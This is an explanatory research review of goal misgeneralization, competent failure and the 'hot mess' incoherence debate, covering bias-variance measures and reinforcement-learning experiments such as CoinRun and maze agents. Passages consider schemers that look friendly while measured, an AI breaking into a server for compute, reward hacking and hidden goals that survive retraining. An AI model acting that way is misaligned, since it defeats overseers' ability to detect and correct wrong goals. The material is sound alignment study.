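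Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data, and it found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960 it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search explicitly, though the gap was smaller in games against Lichess users. So an agent without search plays new positions less well but still has some skill. The tests measured only skill, because the definition of winning never changed.

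An agent that stays skilful across many different goals must also have absorbed a good deal about how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as *n* steps, and that succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. They prove that its choices are enough to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. If the true probability is P, the error is at most:

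√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In effect, the method offers the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. Before ten attempts, the agent must bet on either "at most *k*" openings or "more than *k*". The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 2 and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 3. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about 30% of the time.

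The theorem applies to any design, so even an enormous list of rules would contain this information if it performed well enough. But Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved only that the agent contains the information, not that it uses the information to plan. They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step can be optimal without its choices revealing these probabilities. The theorem does not cover Barnett's lander either, because the lander can pursue only one goal.

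*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings, provided that δ is below one half. The goals have no deadline, so after a well-informed first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the theorem false, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about practical skill from it.

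*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. A habit-like policy that stayed competent almost everywhere would therefore have to contain much of the knowledge a planner relies on, even if it never searched.

### Shah's spectrum

Rohin Shah's view that habit and goal-directed thought lie on a spectrum fits these results fairly well. Shah largely agreed with Barnett. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems will search for whatever scores highest on an explicit objective, but still expected competent failure to be a problem for them. Shah also said that Barnett first wrote on the subject right after the two talked, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

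In the comments on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Shah adds AlphaZero without its tree search to the list of model-free systems that seem fairly goal-directed. Shah also observes that model-free methods usually perform about as well as model-based ones. They often need more experience but often reach higher final performance. Other researchers believe that intelligence and generalisation require something like search, which would make the difference between the two kinds of method more of a threshold.

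However, looking goal-directed in a familiar game is weaker evidence than it seems. Shah's test is whether a goal predicts what an agent will do in new circumstances, and *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a reason to doubt that OpenAI Five would always pass. The program learned by playing against itself, so Shah predicts it will probably cope badly with behaviour it never encountered in training, such as an opponent standing still to turn invisible.

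A model-free agent may also plan internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it no world model, but the researchers found plans in its internal activity that predicted the long-term effects of its actions. Altering those plans changed its behaviour. The agent also played better with extra computing time, and its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. Such an agent belongs near the planning end of Shah's spectrum, whatever its training method, and a competent failure by it would not be an example of failure without search.

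Longer tasks may push agents further towards that end. In the unfinished dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two researchers discuss whether an AI that can complete a novel six-month research project would also break into a server to get more computing power. The first thinks the AI might know how to break in without ever considering it, because an agent can plan in some areas and rely on habit in others. The second argues that any truly novel project contains more than ten steps that differ more from the AI's training than the break-in does, so an AI that can plan those steps should also be able to plan the break-in. The first researcher has no refutation, but isn't sure that an intuitive sense of "different" is the right measure.

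To test how far competent failure can go without planning, researchers would need an agent that has learned the wrong goal and does not search internally. They could then give it an obstacle that its old reactions can't handle. The agent that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' game learned without a world model, but that doesn't show that it wasn't planning, and it cleared only familiar kinds of obstacles.

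## The case that capable agents fail mostly by inconsistency

Barnett and the critics of planning agents disagree about search, but both worry about an agent that consistently pursues the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues doubt that capable models will usually fail in that way. They argue that on long, hard tasks, a model tends to fail differently from one attempt to the next, and on some attempts not at all. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

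The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the later paper. Its evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed machine-learning models, living things, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five more people ranked the entities by intelligence, and the other six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains each one's behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other.

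One reader objected that this notion of coherence overrates simple reflexes. A thermostat appears to pursue a single goal, but something that only reacts to stimuli seems to do so only in a narrow range of surroundings, much like Shah's lookup table. The 2026 paper still reports the survey but relies mainly on experiments.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

If someone gives a model the same question many times, its wrong answers may repeat or scatter. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues use two formulas:

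error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

If a question has four options and the first is correct, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) represents the correct answer. Each of the agent's answers is a vector with a 1 for the option it picks and 0s for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the agent's answers and the correct one. Bias² is the squared distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

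| Agent | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always picks the same wrong option | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Is right 90% of the time, otherwise picks one wrong option | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The mostly correct agent's average answer misses by 0.1 in two places, so its bias² is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The squared distance from this average is 0.02 for a correct attempt and 1.62 for a wrong one, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18.

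This agent makes the fewest mistakes and has the highest error-incoherence. When an agent varies between the correct answer and one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals its chance of being right. The score measures the makeup of an agent's errors and doesn't count how many it makes.

The forum writer RobertM makes this point in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* with the example of a model that has a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. The model scores as almost completely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't consistently work against human interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and change over time. The reply is reassuring only if the errors in the tests are the same kind as the errors people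 fear.

Varied behaviour is also not always a defect. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors changes its move from game to game, and this variation would count as noise in a measure based on one fixed move.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also repaired real software on SWE-bench, where the researchers recorded which of each task's tests the repaired code passed. Other questions were about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

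The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of example questions before the real one and ran three attempts with each set. They also asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models for the probability that each option was correct, so that an unsure model could divide the probability among the options instead of guessing one. In the four-option example, an agent that gives every option 25% on every attempt has an error of 0.75 and an error-incoherence of 0.

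When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. The rise was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. For the multiple-choice safety questions, the paper shows only the question sets with noticeable trends, so that evidence is more selective. In one case, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

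Difficulty could explain much of this, because models reason longer about harder questions. One commenter found the trend unsurprising, since both people and models make more slips on complex tasks. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

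That comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can reach and several others that require a longer one. Suppose half of the attempts are right whatever their length. If all the failed short attempts choose the same wrong option, error-incoherence is 0.5 by the squared-error formula. If the failed long attempts are spread evenly over three wrong options, it is 0.67. In that case the difference comes from the question, and any reasoner that thought about it at length might show the same pattern.

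### Larger models

The effect of model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest, although the researchers call this rise noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

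RobertM accused the paper of selective emphasis, noting that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM had first made the stronger claim that larger models were more coherent in almost every experiment, but withdrew it as sloppy after the commenter David Johnston objected. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the paper's three settings show a robust rise in incoherence and that only the third is mixed. But one of those two is the survey and the other uses very small networks trained on an artificial task, while the mixed setting is the one with actual language models.

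Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, trace the rise largely to the measure. The measure's main version uses logarithms instead of squares, and it averages a model's multiple-choice answers in a way that gives nearly all the weight to the most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. They ran invented answers through the original paper's code, with three options and nine attempts. Eight correct answers out of nine scored 1.000, while the same wrong answer eight times and one correct answer scored 0.125. Three votes for each option, which pure guessing would tend to produce, scored 0.940, whereas the squared-error version gives 0.5.

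Combining many questions can make the problem worse, because the paper divides the total variance by the total error. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each answer ten questions and are scored by squared error. On four of the questions, the weak model always gives the same wrong answer, while the strong model is always right. On the other six, the weak model is right 90% of the time and the strong model 95%. When either model misses one of these six questions, it always gives the same wrong answer to that question.

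| Model | Total variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 6 × 0.18 = 1.08 | 4 × 2 + 6 × 0.2 = 9.2 | 0.12 |
| Strong | 6 × 0.095 = 0.57 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.95 |

The strong model strays from its usual answer half as often as the weak one, yet its score is about eight times as high.

Graham and colleagues then re-analysed the original data with four common measures of inconsistency, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA. So the larger models answered more consistently, even where variance made up a larger share of their remaining errors. Sohl-Dickstein could reply that the paper was meant to measure this share, because its subject is what a model's failures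 look like when it does fail. But the result doesn't mean that larger models behave more erratically, since the re-analysis found the opposite.

This problem does not explain the effect of reasoning length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest. Lower accuracy alone should reduce their error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rises on these questions. Faulty answer keys could contribute to the rise, because the paper assumes that every key is correct. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer is scored as consistently wrong. Models make few errors on easy questions, so faulty keys might account for much of the error there and make it look more consistent than it is.

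### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The experiment closest to the argument about planning agents used small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers wrote an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley. They recorded 20,000 of its runs, each 4,096 steps long, and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict its next step from its current position. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

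Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The planner argument implies the reverse, that skill will carry over to situations where the goal does not.

This is a weak test of that expectation because the training journeys all led to the lowest point, so there was no rival goal for a network to learn. The small networks had a large bias because they eventually failed to follow the right path and stalled. RobertM objects that this is a lack of ability, and that nobody would call a stalled network misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what distinction RobertM had in mind, but it is the one between Mikulik's two axes. A network that gets stuck in the same place every time and one that skilfully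 heads for the wrong place both count as biased.

The variance also means something slightly different here, because it comes from the different starting points and not from changes in behaviour between attempts at the same task. The networks always chose their most probable next symbol, so a second attempt from the same starting point would have ended in the same place.

### Averaging, budgets and noise

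Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the mostly correct agent in the four-option example averaged nine attempts, its variance would drop from 0.18 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email and try again.

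Developers can also let a model reason for longer. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps a model notice mistakes and backtrack. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. They found no clear link with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was *higher* on questions where Qwen3 wrote the word more often.

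They explain the inconsistency partly by small random errors, which accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. They also argue that a language model is by nature a dynamical system, whose state changes from step to step, and that optimisers are a vanishingly small share of all such systems. RobertM quotes a reply by the language model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems able to write grammatical English are a vanishingly small share too, and that training does not sample systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, since developers must work hard for almost any useful property. But in that case, the rarity of optimisers is no reason to think that steady pursuit of a goal is harder to train than grammar.

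### Revisions and newer models

The authors conceded part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper had not studied how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

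In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original said "evidence", and identify the effect of longer reasoning and action as their most robust finding. The abstract of the conference version adds that the effect of model size depends on the task and the experiment. Both texts still include the forecast that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

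Graham and colleagues later measured inconsistency in stronger models. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 175 short questions chosen to leave little room for ambiguity or indifference. They took 20 answers to each question and had another language model sort them into incompatible positions. The models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each gave a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from unclear questions or from choices where a model has no reason to prefer one option. But the test required only short answers, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

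Agents still vary considerably on longer tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, 22.5% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures across repeated runs. It attributes many failures on long tasks to small random errors in choosing tools, which accumulate over the run. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each handled 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times in a simulated cockpit, and 30.6% of model-task pairs had mixed results. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run, it carried out that step in another run of the same task 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. This makes many of the failures look like lapses by agents that were able to perform the missing steps.

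Other failures in the cockpit were much more regular. The model qwen3.7-max succeeded in 59% of its runs and passed 51% of the tasks all three times, so at least 54 of its 90 failed runs must have been on tasks it failed every time. But it may have failed them in a different way each time, so these figures don't show that it was making a consistent mistake.

*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents, including some of the strongest models of late 2026, can rebuild a circuit by experimenting on its pins. GPT-6-Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of the 18 tasks, and its scores on the two runs differed by 15.4 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both runs on 33.3%, with an average difference of 16.0 points. Guidance about the circuit's function reduced these differences to 11.0 and 7.1 points. Two weaker models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had small differences only because they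 scored close to zero on both runs. These benchmarks confirm that capable agents are inconsistent, but they don't show that inconsistency explains most of the agents' errors, because none of them separates bias from variance.

### A missing conflict between goals

The planner argument is about situations where an agent's learned goal and the intended goal would lead to different actions. The hot mess experiments do not create such situations. A model that has learned to give the true answer and one that has learned to give the answer examiners expect will pick the same option on almost every science question. The safety questions come closer to separating the two goals, but they mostly record a model's answers about what it would do.

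Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate as models improve if developers choose a poor objective. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Goal misgeneralization is harder to place in either part, because the feedback in training is correct and the departure appears only afterwards.

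Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model trained until it makes no errors would be a perfect optimiser and would match its training goal perfectly. That is true of the situations in training. But the agent that seeks red objects in a maze of red doors also makes no errors in training, even though its goal is wrong.

The agent in Langosco and colleagues' coin game shows how this could mislead a tester. On levels with the coin in its usual place, the agent's remaining errors would be occasional falls and collisions, which might well look like accidents. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it, and the error became largely bias. RobertM similarly writes, in an answer to Johnston, that schemers would look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein classes schemers as a clear case of bias, since they consistently bring about an outcome nobody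 wanted, but a tester could measure that bias only in a situation where they acted on their hidden aims.

Johnston gives the best defence of the paper's relevance. A skilled agent with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal and rarely has a reason to choose at random. An agent that picked a new goal at random each day would get little done on a long project. So if capable models turn out to have high variance and low bias, that is some evidence against the idea that skill generalises further than the right goal. Johnston thinks it would be fair to call this "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

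For planning agents, the results are mostly evidence about *q*, the chance in the expected-loss model that the agent stays competent. If errors build up over long tasks, *q* is lower than performance on short tasks suggests. The results provide almost no evidence about *p*, the chance that the agent's goal is wrong. And *q* may not stay low, since developers are working hard to make agents reliable over long tasks.

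An agent can also be consistent within each attempt but inconsistent between attempts. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one of three ways, chosen at random at the start of each job, then carries out that misreading skilfully. Its error-incoherence is 0.33 when scored like the four-option question, although every job is a competent failure. Copies of the agent would work at cross purposes, which is the advantage Sohl-Dickstein has in mind, but that wouldn't protect against a plan that one copy can finish alone.

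## What reinforcement-learning experiments show about competent failure

Barnett's red-seeking lander is a thought experiment, but researchers have since trained real agents that go skilfully to the wrong place. They used model-free methods, which suggests that competent failure doesn't need planning. The experiments don't fully settle the question, because model-free training sometimes produces planning inside a network, and most of the experiments changed only things that the agents' skills did not depend on.

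### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Researchers need a definition of goal misgeneralization that excludes mere blunders. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through the new situation. Either the agent was acting to earn some reward R, or it was a "device" that followed some fixed rule *d* regardless of reward. Each explanation gives the path τ a probability:

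p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible rules

η is how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a reward than if it is following a rule.

To check the definition, they scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid and calculated both probabilities. A lower −log p means a better explanation.

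| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always goes to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets its memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The calculation separates the two failures correctly, but it does not depend on how a policy chooses its moves. A table listing the next step towards the old goal for every square would produce the same paths as a planner, and would also count as goal-directed. The devices in this comparison are much simpler than such a table, since they react only to the kind of square directly ahead. Competent failure, as defined here, therefore does not require planning, and the definition cannot be used to tell which agents plan. The calculation also becomes intractable in larger worlds,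 so in video games the researchers had to judge goals from behaviour.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, or a small amount of further training compared with learning the task from scratch, makes it do the task well. A model is pursuing a goal, on their definition, if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. They call this definition provisional, and it doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

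A program that books flights for a user, Alice, illustrates the condition. Alice's true score for a flight is −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 if it flies at night. The program learns weights from Alice's past choices and happens to arrive at +1, −5 and +2 for the same three features. The first three rows below show one of the training choices, and the last two show an invented later choice.

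| Flight | Alice's score | Program's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights select the first flight in training. Given the last two flights, the program books the expensive night flight. Changing three numbers would make it book the right one, so it has the capability and lacks only the goal. No such change would make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that, so a failure on that task would be a capability failure.

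This program searches a list for the highest score, so it is a very simple planner with a wrong goal. The learned agents in the experiments have no such search built in.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on 100,000 generated levels. The agent started each level at the left, and the coin, its only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. The agent's network had no memory and saw one image at a time. In the tests, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place, and the agent generally ignored it and ran past.

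It is hard to measure how completely the agent ignored the coin, because an agent that runs through a level will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right. Armstrong and colleagues think this small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava, not from attraction to the coin. Shah and colleagues, who used another training method and a network with memory, found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that treats the coin as invisible, so it may not have been entirely indifferent.

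The agent's skill was also imperfect. On one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it, and on another it stayed at the left, apparently because of the monsters. How often an agent gets the coin does not distinguish these failures from competent ones, so Langosco and colleagues separately counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization.

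Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy that also serves as a rough version of the quick-tuning test. Their agent observed 50 of the new levels without reward, and a proprietary algorithm derived two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A human picked the first. After 100,000 more training steps, compared with 200 million in the original run, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Although the remedy was incomplete and the work comes from a company with a product to promote, such a large gain from so little training suggests that the agent could already navigate to a coin but had not learned to pursue it.

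The agent was trained using a second output of its network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the final wall permeable. The critic gave a higher value to the position just before the wall than to those beyond it, but the agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases. An agent that planned by seeking situations to which the critic gave high values would have stopped. The policy seems instead to have acquired a tendency to move right, which training with the critic had reinforced. That looks like a habit, although the test can't exclude planning towards some other goal, such as getting as far right as possible.

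Small changes to training had large effects. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. This is encouraging if the developers know which feature to vary, as they did in CoinRun because they had chosen it themselves.

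Similar failures appeared in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner after the cheese moved. An agent trained with the cheese at varying spots near the corner did the same, although the corner had never perfectly predicted the cheese's location. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, which Barnett had proposed in 2019, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, and sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory.

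Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that competent failure requires. Some other goal must coincide with the intended one in training but diverge from it later, and training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because agents otherwise tend to memorise sequences of moves. Varied training, rather than planning, could therefore explain why skill survives outside the training distribution. A habit-like policy trained on 100,000 different levels can respond usefully to most arrangements of obstacles, including new ones.

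A cleaner test would use a policy that cannot do any planning, even hidden planning. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) comes close with a small decision tree, a readable list of branching rules, that learned to reach a goal in a grid containing lava. The goal and the lava never moved in training, and the learned rules suited only that layout. The tree has a wrong goal but does not plan, and the paper presents this as goal misgeneralization. The case is doubtful under Langosco and colleagues' first criterion, however, because a policy that has seen only one layout may have no general skill to retain.

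### The same agent can fail either way

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the game. The agent moves around a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step games does well whether it has learned to prefer shields always or only while there are monsters.

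The test games lasted 200 steps. Agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but the agent trained on short games kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Its behavior fell between pursuing the intended goal and having a fixed preference for shields. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not keep favoring shields. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

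The agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, much as Adams's heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. Shields had acquired a value of their own that outlasted their usefulness. A planner that predicted its score correctly would have left them alone, since shields earn nothing without monsters. The habit therefore seems to have caused the competent failure, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that habits protect against it. The agent's skill also helped create the unfamiliar situation, because an inept agent would not have destroyed the monsters. Something similar happens in Tree Gridworld, where an agent that gets good at chopping trees runs out of them.

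The third case is an agent that Shah and colleagues did not build to fail. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

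When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced its partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It ended with a large negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake, but it kept following the partner.

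One network therefore produced both kinds of failure, depending on what had changed. Flipping the view broke the connection between what the agent saw and what its movements did. The misleading partner left that connection intact and changed only where following would lead. Langosco and colleagues saw the same difference between distorting the contrast and moving the coin. A habit-like policy, then, fails incompetently when a change disrupts the cues its skills depend on, not simply because it is habit-like. A planner that receives a flipped image could fail in the same way, unless it can work out that the image is upside down.

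These examples show that model-free agents can fail competently, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their cases to produce the failure. They suggest taking features that stay fixed in training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many lead to a wrong goal.

### What 108 maze agents preferred

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) come closer to a systematic survey. Their agents moved through small random mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. There were three colours and four shapes, so they trained 12 agents, one for each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and retrained each copy on a different red or black object, which added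 96 agents for a total of 108.

Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never had to compare. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as chess players have ratings:

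P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B)) / 400))

If object A scores 200 more than object B, the agent should choose A over B about 76% of the time. If object C scores 200 more than A, the agent should choose C over B 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, C to A, and B to C.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each of the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. (The 89.73% figure also covers 190 further agents, most of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.) The agents' choice of object, at least, was therefore not erratic outside their training distribution.

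Consistent preferences do not by themselves amount to competent failure. For an agent with a single training goal, only 23 of the 276 pairs include that goal. If an agent trained on red crosses meets a blue cross and a red ring, neither choice is a mistake, because nobody has specified what it should do. On average, the agents also scored the objects below the option of reaching nothing, which means they did not pursue most of them. Some episodes may have ended without a choice because the agent was lost, and others because neither object attracted it, but the scores do not distinguish between these cases.

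Agents trained in two stages come closer to the failure that safety researchers fear. One agent, trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds afterwards, although the second stage had never rewarded them. Across all such agents, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value. A developer who retrained an agent and then tested it only on the new task would see it perform well and have no reason to suspect that the earlier goal was still there.

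Earlier training also affected later learning. An agent that had first learned to pursue red diamonds and then trained on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Its existing attraction to red already produced much of the behavior that the new training rewarded.

Brown and Young account for both effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training adjusts the weights of the current goal until its value reaches a target. In the simplest case, all weights start at zero, the target is 1, and training divides any shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape:

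| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the later training doesn't change the weights for blue and diamond, so they persist. In the third row, a red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins. Training adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross, so the cross ends with half the weight it has in the first row.

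The full model also allows some features to matter more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. On training histories that Brown and Young had held back, the model's prediction error was 0.153, against 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version given only the latest goal had an error of 0.207. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.155, so the effects of order are real but explain little of the variation.

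The model resembles one that psychologists use for conditioning in animals, in which an established cue can block learning about a new one. It does not predict the results of actions. Preferences can evidently persist without any forecasting, much like the cached values that keep a rat pressing a lever. However, the model describes only which object an agent goes to, not how it finds its way there.

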